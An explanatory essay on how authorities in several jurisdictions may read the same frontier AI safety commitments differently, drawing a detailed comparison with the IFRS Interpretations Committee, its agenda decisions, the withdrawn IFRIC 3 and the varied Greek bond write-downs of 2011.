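# Divergent Readings of One AI Safety Commitment Across Jurisdictions

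## What is a shared AI safety commitment, and who decides what it means?

A shared AI safety commitment is a promise or duty about the safety of advanced AI that authorities in more than one jurisdiction interpret from the same, or nearly the same, wording. The companies bound by it are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes define these developers by the computing power used in training and, in the United States, partly by revenue. Their safety promises were at first entirely voluntary, but laws now cover much of the same ground. According to METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models and maintains a comparison of the rules, developers have had to comply with the EU's AI Act since August 2025 and with California's statute since January 2026, and the laws of New York and Illinois take effect on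 1 January 2027. Several public bodies can therefore judge whether a company has kept the same promise, and they may well reach different conclusions.

### Safety frameworks

Developers usually make these promises in a safety framework, a document that sets out how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. The updated version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025.

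Most of them centre on a capability threshold, which describes something a model might be able to do that would make it dangerous without further safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, set a threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer tests its models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer has committed to applying the safeguards it named in advance, such as tighter security around the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy) or limits on what users can get out of the model. Eight of the twelve companies also set conditions under which they would halt development.

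The twelve documents differ a good deal, and much of their language is loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored all twelve, reports commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to determine whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54 per cent, three times the current median. The question of who decides what a commitment means starts with this vagueness, because loose wording leaves more room for disagreement. Two officials could argue at length over "we will apply appropriate safeguards", but they would have little to argue about in "we will test the model within ten days".

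### The Seoul commitments

A handful of companies had frameworks before May 2024, and the AI Seoul Summit that month made the practice a shared commitment. On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. Samsung Electronics and Naver are South Korean, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, and the other three are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, which brought the number to twenty.

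AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI laws and policies, has eight numbered paragraphs. The companies commit to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. They are to assess risks across a model's whole life, including before deployment, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they will stay below those thresholds. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the thresholds, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also commit to assigning people and money to the work, reporting publicly on how they are carrying it out, and explaining how outsiders are involved in checking them.

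A note at the end of the text adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the commitments do not say who should make that assessment. Where a company cannot publish details, it should share them with "trusted actors", including its home government, defined as that of the country where it has its headquarters. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the United States government, not the British government, which announced the commitments and keeps the list of signatories. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they give public reasons.

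The text attaches no penalty to a breach. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Britain relies on persuasion to hold companies to the Seoul commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) describes an early sign of difficulty with this approach. Politico had reported that three of four major developers had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute access to unreleased models, as they had agreed to do at the previous summit. Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". But the text needs interpretation,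 because it leaves open basic matters such as what counts as deploying a model.

### One framework, several readers

OpenAI shows how one promise comes to have several readers. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a document that explains how its practices fit the new laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does two legal jobs at once. In California it is the framework that the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires of large developers. In the European Union it is the public summary of a framework that OpenAI keeps under the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI. (Following the Code is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. A developer that declines to sign it, as Meta did, must show compliance by other means.)

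The two regimes bind a developer to its framework in different ways. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, under which a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The legislature prescribed the topics a framework has to cover and left the content largely to the company, but the duty to comply makes whatever the company writes binding on it. A developer that departs from its framework risks a penalty of up to one million dollars per violation, according to METR. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory has to implement its framework and give it to the European AI Office, the body within the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026. OpenAI also has a different company responsible for compliance in each jurisdiction, OpenAI OpCo LLC in California and OpenAI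 Ireland Limited in the EU.

Then there is the UK, where the same OpenAI is a Seoul signatory and owes a safety framework as a matter of honour.

Companies have begun to separate what they promise regulators from what they promise the public. OpenAI keeps its older Preparedness Framework alongside the new document, to cover practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulation, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Officials in London and Sacramento may therefore be reading different documents from the same company. It is debatable whether a company can determine which document binds it by how it labels them. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a voluntary policy could plausibly fit that definition too.

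### Text, reading and enforcement

Authorities may treat the same company differently for three possible reasons, which an invented example helps to distinguish. Suppose a developer promises: "We test every new model for dangerous capabilities before deployment." It finishes training a model in February. In March its own engineers start using the model to write code. On 1 April a dozen business customers get early access. The developer runs its tests in the second half of April and releases the model to the public in May.

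Authorities in countries A, B and C read that one sentence differently. A's officials take "deployment" to mean release to the public, so they conclude that the developer kept its promise. B's officials date deployment from the first outside customer, and find that the tests came some weeks too late. C's officials think a company deploys a model as soon as it uses the model for real work, even in its own offices, and they date the breach to March. The authorities have the same text and the same facts but disagree about what the words mean, which is called a **difference of reading**.

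Suppose instead that C's parliament had passed its own rule requiring testing before "any use, including internal use". C would still be stricter than A, but the two countries would have different rules rather than different readings of the same rule. This is a **difference of text**. It is much easier for a developer to handle, because its lawyers can compare the two rules in January and follow the stricter one.

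A and B could instead have a **difference of enforcement**. Suppose they agree that deployment starts with the first outside customer, and both conclude that the developer broke its promise. B investigates and fines the developer, while A, which has two officials for the entire industry, does nothing.

Differences in text, enforcement and reading can look much the same in the news, where one country punished the company and another left it alone, but they need different remedies. Whoever wrote the text has to remove a difference in wording. A difference in enforcement shrinks only when the inactive authority gains the staff, powers or will to act. A common interpreter could help only with a difference in reading, because explanation can't resolve the other two. Anyone who proposes such a body as the answer to inconsistent AI regulation therefore ought to show first that a good part of the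 inconsistency comes from different readings.

The example resembles a real case. OpenAI promises in its framework to evaluate models "before deployment" but does not define deployment, though it also refers there to models it has deployed externally "and in some cases internally". SB 53 limits "deploy" to making a model available to a third party, and excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The dozen business customers' access in April could count as deployment under SB 53 or not, depending on its primary purpose. Neither document settles whether a Californian official should read OpenAI's word as the statute defines it or as OpenAI uses it.

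### Interpreters, enforcers and forum-shopping

An enforcer is a public authority that can investigate and sanction a breach within its own territory. An interpreter is a body whose reading of a text others follow when they apply it, whether or not the body can punish anyone. One can identify an enforcer by looking up its legal powers, but a body with a broad mandate is not an interpreter if everyone ignores its readings.

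The same institution can both enforce a commitment and interpret it. The European AI Office can enforce the AI Act, and companies that have signed the Code have good reason to heed its explanations of what a passage requires, although the EU's courts have the final say. In California, the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, as the lawyers Gray and Noveroske note in a guide for company counsel, but in a contested case a judge decides what the statute and the framework mean. The British government cannot penalize a breach of the Seoul commitments, but it could still become their interpreter if companies and other governments accepted its reading as final.

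Private auditors will also help decide what a commitment means. From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements, including whether it followed its own framework. METR stresses that the audit checks procedure, not whether the models are safe. But to judge whether a company tested a model "before deployment", an auditor must decide what counts as deployment. If a few firms end up auditing all the developers, their interpretations might spread far beyond Illinois, though this is speculative for now.

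Lawyers call it forum-shopping when a claimant files suit wherever the courts are friendliest. For AI commitments, it means a developer arranging its affairs so that the authority with the most favourable reading decides. The developer in the example would like A to decide, since A's officials think it did nothing wrong. This would help only if A's decision counted in place of B's, perhaps because all the early customers were in A. If customers in B also had the model, B could still judge the matter for its own territory, where A's reading would carry very little weight. Forum-shopping therefore requires both a disagreement between authorities and a developer with some influence over which of them decides.

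### The comparison with accounting

Accountants have faced a similar problem for longer. The IFRS Accounting Standards are a single set of rules for company accounts, written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) and required or permitted in many countries. National authorities enforce them within their own countries, using their own powers. When people disagree about what a standard means, they can ask the IFRS Interpretations Committee. It often responds by publishing an agenda decision, which explains why the question needs no new rule and frequently how the existing rules apply. The Committee cannot fine a company or overrule a national regulator, so its influence depends on companies, auditors and regulators following what it publishes.

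The comparison is fair in the respects that bear most directly on differences of reading. In both fields, officials who answer to different governments read the same wording, much of it calls for judgement, and large companies stand to gain or lose money depending on the outcome. The AI rules also overlap enough to make the comparison worthwhile. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. It found that all of them call for a safety framework but disagree about key definitions and scope.

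The comparison may fail because AI commitments have no single author. The IASB writes every standard that the Committee explains, and can change a standard if no explanation is adequate. By contrast, legislators in Brussels, Sacramento, Albany and Springfield each wrote their own law, the Seoul commitments came out of an agreement between companies and two governments, and each developer writes its own framework and can be penalised for departing from it. An interpreter of AI commitments could not amend the texts it explained, but the regulated company could amend some of them whenever it liked. Under SB 53, a developer that dislikes how an authority reads its framework can rewrite it, at least for the future, if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days of a material change.

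## How does the IFRS Interpretations Committee give one answer to many countries?

The IFRS Interpretations Committee explains the IFRS Standards to companies, but it did not write the Standards and cannot punish companies. It is part of the IFRS Foundation, a not-for-profit corporation with its main office in London. The Foundation also houses the IASB, which writes the Standards. The Foundation's trustees appoint the Committee's fourteen voting members, who work with the Standards day to day. Under the IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026), which sets the procedure for both bodies, members vote on their independent views and do not represent a firm or a constituency. Regulators attend as observers, without a vote.

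Until 2010 the Committee was called the International Financial Reporting Interpretations Committee, or IFRIC, and accountants still use the old initials. Its most frequent product is the agenda decision, which is formally a refusal to change the rules. As late as 2019 the Handbook's term for it was "rejection notice". By then, however, the Committee regularly explained its refusals, and these explanations mattered much more than the refusals themselves.

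### From a question to an agenda decision

Anyone with an interest in company accounts can submit a question, including companies, auditors, regulators and investors. Most questions arrive as formal written submissions, but the staff have also written up a question that an investor raised informally. The Committee often consults national standard-setters and others before it decides.

It then considers whether the question calls for a change in the rules. Under the April 2026 Handbook, four conditions must all hold:

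- The matter has widespread effect. The transaction is common, or likely to become so, and companies account for it differently, or probably will, to a material extent.
- The Standards need new or changed requirements, because the existing ones give companies no adequate basis for working out the accounting.
- The existing Standards, and the statement of concepts behind them, leave room for an efficient solution.
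- The matter is narrow enough to handle efficiently, but not so narrow that the work would cost more than it is worth.

If all four hold, a simple majority of the members present decides whether to draft a formal Interpretation or recommend that the IASB make a small amendment. If any fails, the Committee writes an agenda decision.

An agenda decision interprets the Standards only if it includes explanatory material, and whether it does depends on which condition failed. The IFRS Foundation's *Consistent application of IFRS Accounting Standards* (2025), a presentation by the Committee's chair, Bruce Mackenzie, and colleagues, describes a recent question about whether companies could treat spending on carbon credits as an intangible asset. The Committee said it had found no evidence that the matter was widespread, and it did not explain the accounting. When someone asked how to account for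 guarantees that a company issues on another's debts, the Committee concluded that the Standards already gave an adequate basis for an answer, so it added explanatory material that goes through the relevant requirements in order.

The presentation also defines "diversity" narrowly. Differences between companies count if they arise because people understand a requirement differently or have overlooked it, but not if they come from different facts or different judgements about the facts. Universities, for example, spread tuition fees over different periods, but the evidence suggested that their circumstances differed, so the Committee saw no diversity to resolve. The Committee was also asked when an economy becomes hyperinflationary, and found that people gave different weights to the indicators in the Standard, which is a matter of judgement.

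So the Committee deals only with differences over what a standard means, and leaves alone much of what an outsider would call inconsistency. This matters for AI because two officials who disagree about whether a safeguard is "appropriate" may understand the word in the same way but weigh the evidence differently. The Committee's approach would leave that disagreement unresolved.

When the Committee has an answer, it publishes a tentative agenda decision and invites comments, normally for 60 days. After discussing the comments in public, it can confirm the decision, revise it and consult again, or reconsider whether the rules need to change. Confirmation takes a simple majority of the members present, which could be as few as six votes because the quorum is ten.

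The IASB then considers the decision at a public meeting, where its members say whether they object to either of two conclusions: that the rules need no change, and that the decision itself adds or changes no requirement. If four or more object, the Committee cannot publish the decision, and the IASB decides what to do next.

### The heavier route

The Committee develops a formal IFRIC Interpretation when it finds that the Standards need to be supplemented. It publishes a draft, considers the comments and votes again. The Interpretation becomes part of the Standards once the IASB ratifies it.

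| | Agenda decision | IFRIC Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Explains the Standards, but is not part of them | Part of the Standards |
| Public comment | Normally 60 days | Normally at least 90 days |
| Committee vote | Simple majority of members present | No more than four members against |
| The IASB's role | Can stop publication if four or more members object | Ratifies with eight votes, or nine if it has fourteen members |
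| Start date | None; companies get "sufficient time" | A mandatory date in the text |

Inside the Committee, an Interpretation is much harder to pass than an agenda decision, because five opponents can block an Interpretation while a bare majority can carry an agenda decision. The two routes differ less at the IASB than the word "ratify" suggests. An Interpretation needs IASB members' active support, but it can be ratified even if five of the fourteen vote against it. An agenda decision needs no active support, but four objections are enough to stop it. Four objections would also stop an Interpretation at the draft stage.

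### Are agenda decisions binding?

Agenda decisions "cannot add or change requirements" in the Standards, according to the IFRS Foundation's Handbook. Yet a company must apply the Standards "reflecting the explanatory material in agenda decisions", and it isn't obvious how both can be true.

In a December 2019 paper for the IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook Review*, the Foundation's staff explained why companies that report under the Standards have to follow agenda decisions. In their view, an agenda decision adds no new duty, because it only sets out what the Standards already require for a particular set of facts. A company that accounts for substantively the same facts differently is therefore not applying the Standards, which it has to follow.

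The conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends heavily on the Committee having read the Standard correctly. If it hasn't, the agenda decision describes a requirement that doesn't exist, and by the staff's own reasoning nobody has to follow it. Courts have this problem to a lesser degree, if at all, because they have the authority, which the Committee lacks, to bind the parties even if the judge has made a mistake.

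A company also cannot appeal. One securities regulator suggested allowing appeals, for instance to the Monitoring Board, the group of public authorities that oversees the trustees. The staff rejected this because it would let an unhappy party override the procedure and might threaten the independence of the Committee and the IASB. A company that thinks the Committee is wrong must make its case to its auditor, and then perhaps to its national enforcer.

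There is also an awkward question about evidence. The Committee explains a requirement because companies have read it in different ways. Several people who wrote to the Foundation in 2019 argued that such differences prove the text is inadequate, in which case it needs rewriting. The staff answered that the Committee considers the reasons for each reading before it decides, and that any rule change, however small, creates costs around the world. That is a fair reply to the general point, since people do misread perfectly adequate texts. It works less well for close votes. Critics gave the example of a decision that passes by eight votes to six. If six of fourteen specialists can't support the conclusion after months of analysis, it is hard to believe that an ordinary finance director had an adequate basis for reaching it. (Some of the six might accept the accounting and simply want a clearer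 rule, so the vote is only a rough measure of disagreement about meaning.)

The dispute reached its peak in April 2019, when the trustees proposed changes to the Handbook. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Amendments to the Due Process Handbook* (2020), the proposals drew 53 letters, and most of the comments concerned agenda decisions. At that time the Handbook described explanatory material as "helpful, informative and persuasive", wording that very few people liked. According to IAS Plus' *Items not added to the agenda*, the Committee had earlier used an even weaker description, publishing its explanations "for information only".

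A staff summary from October 2019, also part of the IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook Review* (2019), quotes some of the letters. The accounting firm Deloitte wanted most agenda decisions to have "the mandatory status they already enjoy in practice". Groups representing companies, along with a regulator and a national standard-setter, wanted the Handbook to state that the explanations were not binding. France's standard-setter was concerned that a correct reading could still produce accounts of little use to investors. In such cases, it wanted to suspend the decision until the IASB had considered changing the Standard. The staff objected that companies could then ignore any requirement they judged unhelpful. Brazil's representatives reported that some of their members would send questions to national bodies first, and to the Committee only if those bodies could not answer. This would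 have reduced the Committee's workload but increased the number of bodies interpreting the Standards.

In 2020, the trustees' oversight committee replaced "helpful, informative and persuasive" with the present wording, under which companies must apply the Standards in a way that reflects the explanations. To balance this firmer wording, it gave the IASB its power to object. The staff had considered requiring a larger majority in the Committee instead, but preferred an independent check by the body that writes the Standards. They estimated that this check would have delayed the previous year's decisions by only four weeks on average.

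The check partly fixes the weakness in the Foundation's argument, because a misreading is less likely to survive when the body that wrote the text sees it first and can stop it. AI commitments have no single author who could do the same.

 

The reporting specialist David Hardidge describes agenda decisions as "mandatory by implication" in *Clarifying compliance IFRIC agenda decisions*, an article in INTHEBLACK, an Australian accounting body's magazine. *IFRS IC Agenda Decisions*, from Australia's standard-setter, the AASB, repeats the Foundation's explanation of the decisions' authority.

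### How long is "sufficient time"?

The Foundation expects companies to have "sufficient time" after an agenda decision to decide whether they need to change their accounting, and then to gather the data or adapt their systems. It allows this time even though it reasons that an agenda decision only describes what the Standards required all along. Taken strictly, that reasoning would imply that a company that did something else was wrong and should correct its accounting immediately.

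The distinction between correcting an error and changing an accounting policy underlies this. A company that corrects an error tells investors that its earlier accounts were wrong. The Foundation wanted to spare companies that had applied a Standard in good faith from that admission, so in 2019 the trustees proposed to say that agenda decisions often provide "new information". Respondents saw the difficulty of claiming that an explanation contains new information but changes nothing. The final text refers to "additional insights" instead, which is better drafting but leaves most of the tension in place.

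Sue Lloyd, who then chaired the Committee, gave a rough length for the period in a March 2019 article, which the IFRS Foundation's October summary quotes. She wrote that it depended on the company and the change, but that the IASB had in mind "a matter of months rather than years". The European Securities and Markets Authority, which brings together the EU's securities regulators, opposed allowing any such period. It argued that the underlying requirements were in most cases already in force, so companies had no claim to "an arbitrary delay". The regulators' argument is more logical, but the Foundation's position is more practical, because a company can't rebuild several years of records immediately.

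Some respondents asked for a fixed date in each decision. The staff replied that a decision that changes no requirement cannot have an effective date. Two companies in different countries may therefore accept the same explanation but adopt it at different times, with a different enforcer judging each delay. The IFRS Foundation's *Finalising the amendments* (2026) reports that a few of the 39 letters repeated the request when the trustees consulted on the Handbook again. The staff recommended no change.

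The April 2026 revision did address what happens to an explanation when the text it explains changes. Many agenda decisions referred to IAS 1, which a new Standard, IFRS 18, was replacing. The Handbook now provides for the IASB to withdraw a decision if the requirements it explains have changed or been removed, and to update the references if the requirements carry over unchanged. The IASB can also ask the Committee to revise a decision that would otherwise be withdrawn. In 2025 the Committee proposed new references for nine decisions and a new explanation for a tenth. A library of AI explanations would probably need far more upkeep, because developers can revise their frameworks so freely.

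The 2026 revision also confirmed that the Foundation's newer board, which writes sustainability reporting standards, has no interpretations committee of its own. Many respondents had recommended creating one, or at least considering it.

### A worked example: the cost of setting up cloud software

Many companies now pay for access to software that runs on a supplier's computers, known as software as a service. Before they can use it, they may spend heavily to configure it (adjust its existing settings) or customise it (change its code or write more). Suppose a company spends €10 million on this work and expects to use the software for five years. It can spread the expense at €2 million a year if it treats the cost as an asset, but the whole €10 million comes out of the first year's profit if it treats it as an immediate expense.

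The Committee had addressed software-as-a-service arrangements in March 2019, but companies still disagreed about how to account for the set-up costs. Grant Thornton reports that the Committee's inquiries found a range of internal policies, including expensing the full amount. According to BDO's *SAAS implementation costs*, other companies had recorded the costs as intangible assets, even though they usually treated the software arrangement itself as a service.

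The submission described a customer who receives only a right to access software and pays for configuration or customisation at the start. Forvis Mazars' *Understanding the accounting for configuration or customisation costs* (2021) sets out the two questions that followed: whether the customer should recognise a separate intangible asset and, if not, how it should account for the payment.

The Committee published a tentative decision in December 2020. IAS Plus' *Maintenance and consistent application* notes that some respondents pointed to shortcomings in the existing requirements. The Committee still concluded in March 2021 that it did not need to change the rules. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRIC Update March 2021* (2021) lists the decision for the IASB's April meeting. The IASB did not block it, and the Foundation published it that month, about four months after the tentative decision.

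The answer, which appears in the IFRS Foundation's *Compilation of Agenda Decisions—Volume 4* (2021), depended on control. Under IAS 38, the Standard on intangible assets, a company can recognise an asset only if it controls the resource. The supplier controls the cloud software, so a customer who pays to configure it often has no separate asset to recognise. The exception is work that produces additional code that the customer can benefit from and keep others from using. Otherwise the customer records an expense as it receives the service. If an outside consultant does the configuration in the first year, the €10 million in the example is an expense of that year. If the supplier does it, and the work is inseparable from access to the software, the customer spreads the cost over the period of access.

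BDO warned Australian clients that many of them might have to remove these costs from their balance sheets for the year ending 30 June 2021 and restate the previous year's figures. This was a forecast and doesn't show how many companies did so, but it does show how quickly an explanation could affect accounts without any change to the wording of IAS 38.

BDO explained the decision to companies in Australia, Grant Thornton to companies in Brazil, and Forvis Mazars to companies in Britain. The Financial Reporting Advisory Board's *IFRS Interpretations Committee Summary of Announcements* reported it to those responsible for accounts in the British public sector. None of them needed an instruction from the Committee. Accounting firms already treated agenda decisions as compulsory in practice, and a company that wants a clean audit report has a strong reason to do what its auditor considers compulsory.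 Much of the Committee's influence across borders probably comes from this pressure from auditors, and comparatively little from the wording of the Handbook.

### More explanation over time

The cloud decision is typical of a long trend towards fuller answers. Ramassa and Quagli (2024), in *Interpreting IFRS*, examined the Committee's agenda decisions from 2002 to 2019 and found that it gradually added more explanatory material and made its decisions more complete and nuanced. They interpret this as a search for legitimacy, in which the Committee responded to criticism by giving people more of the help they had asked for. The IFRS Foundation's staff similarly recall that in 2012 stakeholders had criticised the Committee for declining to change a rule without explaining how to apply the existing one.

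Ramassa and Quagli describe deciding how much to explain as a balancing act. The Standards rest on broad principles, and each detailed answer moves them a little closer to a book of rules. But if the Committee explains too little, local interpretations develop and consistency suffers. The study is good evidence of how the Committee's writing changed, but it does not test whether companies in different countries then produced more similar accounts, which is what someone designing an interpreter for AI commitments would most want to know.

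### What the Committee cannot do

The Committee has no inspectors and no power to demand a company's records. It answers a question about a described set of facts, and each company then decides whether its own facts are substantively the same. The auditor may challenge that decision, and a national enforcer may review it later, but the Committee takes no part. A company that wants to avoid an unwelcome agenda decision can therefore accept the explanation and argue that its own contracts are different.

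The Committee also cannot order a company to correct its accounts, and it has no procedure for overruling a national regulator that accepts accounts contradicting an agenda decision. The IASB could then make the Standard more explicit, but the same regulator would enforce the new text.

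## Did national authorities still read IFRS differently?

Companies in different countries kept accounting differently after they adopted IFRS, but only some of the differences came from interpreting the same words differently. Some arose because the EU deleted provisions it disliked, and many others came from options the Standards offer. The best-documented dispute over interpretation dates from 2011, when some European banks and insurers booked losses of 21 per cent on Greek government bonds and others booked more than 50 per cent on similar bonds.

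### What the EU removed from IAS 39

An IFRS Standard becomes law in the EU only when the European Commission adopts it, a step known as endorsement. The European Financial Reporting Advisory Group (EFRAG) advises the Commission on whether to endorse a Standard, and the Accounting Regulatory Committee, whose members represent national governments, gives an opinion. Listed companies in the EU had to use the endorsed Standards from 1 January 2005. A few weeks before that date, the Commission endorsed IAS 39, the Standard on financial instruments such as loans, bonds and derivatives, but left out two parts.

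One was the full fair value option, which let a company choose to carry financial instruments, including its own debts, at their current value. A company that used the option for its bonds could, oddly, report a gain when its own credit worsened, because bonds fall in value when investors doubt they will be repaid. The recitals to a later European Commission regulation record that the European Central Bank, banking supervisors and securities regulators all worried about inappropriate use of the option, particularly for a company's own liabilities.

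The other part concerned hedging. Customers can take money out of a current account at any time, but across thousands of accounts a large and fairly stable sum stays put, which banks call core deposits. Banks often hedge the interest-rate risk on that sum as a whole. Many of them argued, according to the European Commission's 2004 regulation, that IAS 39 did not let them use hedge accounting for core deposits on a portfolio basis and would force costly changes on them. (Hedge accounting lets a company report the gains and losses on a hedge alongside those on the thing it hedges, so that they offset each other.)

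A qualified majority of member states supported the deletions on 1 October 2004, and the Commission adopted its regulation on 19 November. A Q&A published by Mondo Visione (2004), a financial markets news service, stresses that the Commission only removed provisions and did not add or replace any. Under the European Commission's explanatory memorandum, the Commission could adopt part of a Standard if the omitted provisions were separable, but not if the rest would become meaningless without them.

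Even the EU ended up with more than one version of IAS 39. A member state could require the original rules on core deposits, and where it did not, each company could choose between the original and the modified version (IAS Plus, *ARC endorses IAS 39 with two parts modified*, 2004).

The European Commission wanted the deletions to be temporary. In its press release *Accounting standards* (2004), it expected the IASB to amend the fair value option by December 2004 and the hedging provisions by September 2005. The IASB proposed a narrower fair value option, and member states strongly supported adopting it in May 2005. The hedging dispute lasted much longer, and EFRAG (2020) was still discussing the deletion, which accountants call a carve-out, sixteen years later.

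The difference here was in the text of the rules. European banks understood the hedging rules and objected to them, so an explanation from the IFRS Interpretations Committee would not have helped. The deletions were at least public, so an investor comparing a French bank with an Australian one could find out which provisions the EU had removed.

### A correct interpretation that did not survive

Months later, the EU opposed one of the Committee's own Interpretations, IFRIC 3, which dealt with emission allowances. Under schemes like the one the EU started in 2005, governments give or sell companies allowances to emit greenhouse gases, and each company must later hand back enough to cover its emissions.

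The Committee had published a draft in May 2003, and EFRAG's project page, *IFRIC*, summarises its main proposals. A company would record its allowances as intangible assets and treat any it received free as a government grant. As it emitted gas, it would also record a growing liability to hand allowances back, normally measured at their market price.

For example, a factory might receive free allowances for 1,000 tonnes of emissions when the price is €10 a tonne, then emit exactly 1,000 tonnes during the year. If the price has risen to €15 by December, the factory has a liability of €15,000, but allowances kept at their original value are an asset of only €10,000. After counting the €10,000 grant as income, the factory reports a loss of €5,000, even though it holds every allowance it needs. It could revalue the allowances, but that gain would go directly to equity and leave the loss in the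 year's profit figure.

EFRAG objected to both effects, calling them a measurement mismatch and a reporting mismatch, and recommended that the Commission reject the Interpretation (quoted in IAS Plus' *EFRAG recommends that the EC not endorse IFRIC 3*, 2005). The European employers' federation, UNICE, had already supported rejection in *EFRAG's Draft Endorsement Advice Letter on IFRIC 3* (2005), arguing that IFRIC 3 did not allow a true and fair account of emission rights. By 20 May the Commission had asked the IASB to defer the Interpretation's start date, as IAS Plus' *Report from the 20 May 2005 ARC meeting* (2005) notes.

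The IASB withdrew IFRIC 3 in June 2005, less than seven months after its publication. In its official account of the meeting, the IASB (2005) reaffirmed that IFRIC 3 was "an appropriate interpretation of existing IFRSs" and attributed the mismatches, which it acknowledged, to the underlying Standards. It said it withdrew the interpretation because the matter had become less urgent, as markets for allowances were still thin and governments had not yet allocated them all. According to unofficial notes in IAS Plus' *IFRIC 3*, the vote was twelve to one with one abstention, and staff opened the discussion by describing EFRAG's refusal to recommend endorsement.

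European opposition probably influenced the withdrawal, though the official reason may well be sincere. If the IASB had kept IFRIC 3 and the EU had refused to endorse it, companies elsewhere would have had to follow an Interpretation that European companies could ignore. The withdrawal avoided that split but left all companies without specific guidance. European securities regulators then listed emission rights among the areas that IFRS did not specifically address and asked companies to disclose clearly whichever treatment they had selected (*CESR reminds issuers and investors about the importance of clear and transparent*, carried by Mondo Visione).

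So a large jurisdiction could in effect overrule the interpreter for the whole world without showing that the interpreter had misread anything. Agenda decisions are less exposed to this because of their weaker legal status: they are not part of the Standards, so the EU has nothing to endorse. Some people who wrote to the IFRS Foundation in 2019 warned that raising that status might affect endorsement. The Committee now relies heavily on agenda decisions, though it would be a stretch to attribute that to IFRIC 3. IFRS Foundation slides show 47 agenda decisions, eight narrow amendments and no formal Interpretations over the five years to 2024.

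### One set of rules for Greek bonds

The deletions from IAS 39 did not affect its rules on impairment, under which a company writes down an asset that has lost value. So in the summer of 2011, every listed bank and insurer in the EU was applying the same wording to its Greek government bonds.

IAS 39 required objective evidence that something had already gone wrong, such as serious financial difficulty of the borrower, before a company could book an impairment. A drop in market price was not enough by itself. How large the loss should be then depended on how the company had classified the bond:

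- For a bond it intended to hold to maturity, the company estimated the payments it still expected and discounted them at the bond's original interest rate. The market price did not normally enter the calculation.
- For a bond available for sale, the company used the current fair value. If the bond was impaired, the whole shortfall against what the company had paid counted against profit.

Accountants sort fair values into three levels. Level 1 is a quoted price in an active market. Level 2 comes from a model that uses observable data, such as the prices of similar bonds. Level 3 depends partly on inputs that outsiders cannot observe. A company had to use level 1 where an active market existed.

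Gebhardt's *Case Study* (2015), prepared for the European Parliament, follows a Greek bond with a 6 per cent coupon, maturing in July 2019. On 30 June 2011, the date of the half-year accounts, the bond traded at 50.63 per cent of its face value. A company that had paid €1,000 for it and classified it as available for sale should have booked a loss of €493.70. By Gebhardt's reasoning, every other holder that classified it this way should have booked the same figure.

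Many companies used a lower number, 21 per cent, from the rescue plan for Greece that European leaders proposed on 21 July, after the half-year had ended but before most companies had published their accounts. This was the implied loss in present value for private bondholders who voluntarily exchanged their bonds, assuming a discount rate of 9 per cent.

### What the banks and insurers booked

According to an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Observer, *European banks criticised over Greek writedowns* (2011), the French companies BNP Paribas and CNP Assurances wrote down their Greek bonds by 21 per cent, while the German bank Commerzbank wrote down bonds available for sale by 51 per cent and those it planned to hold to maturity by 21 per cent. An LSE commentary (2011) put the write-downs at 53 per cent for the British bank HSBC and 22 per cent for Société Générale.

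BNP Paribas argued that market prices did not represent the bonds' fair value because there was so little trading. It had taken a 21 per cent loss on the €2.3 billion of its bonds that matured before the end of 2020, which came to €534 million including the effect on its insurance business, according to BNP Paribas (2011). Société Générale had used its own model, and claimed that it gave a harsher result than market prices would have. That is surprising, because the bond in Gebhardt's example was trading at about half its face value. Both BNP Paribas and CNP said their auditors had accepted the figures. Auditors' agreement helps to spread the Committee's explanations across countries, but here auditors accepted sharply different answers.

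Comparing total losses with total holdings can mislead. Gebhardt's survey lists an €811 million impairment on €1,142 million of Greek bonds at Royal Bank of Scotland, and €202 million on €5,300 million at Crédit Agricole. The gap looks enormous, but the totals mix categories and maturities. The comparison between Commerzbank's 51 per cent and the 21 per cent that BNP Paribas applied is stronger, because IAS 39 called for fair value for both banks' available-for-sale bonds. (Even there, the two banks may have held bonds with different maturities.)

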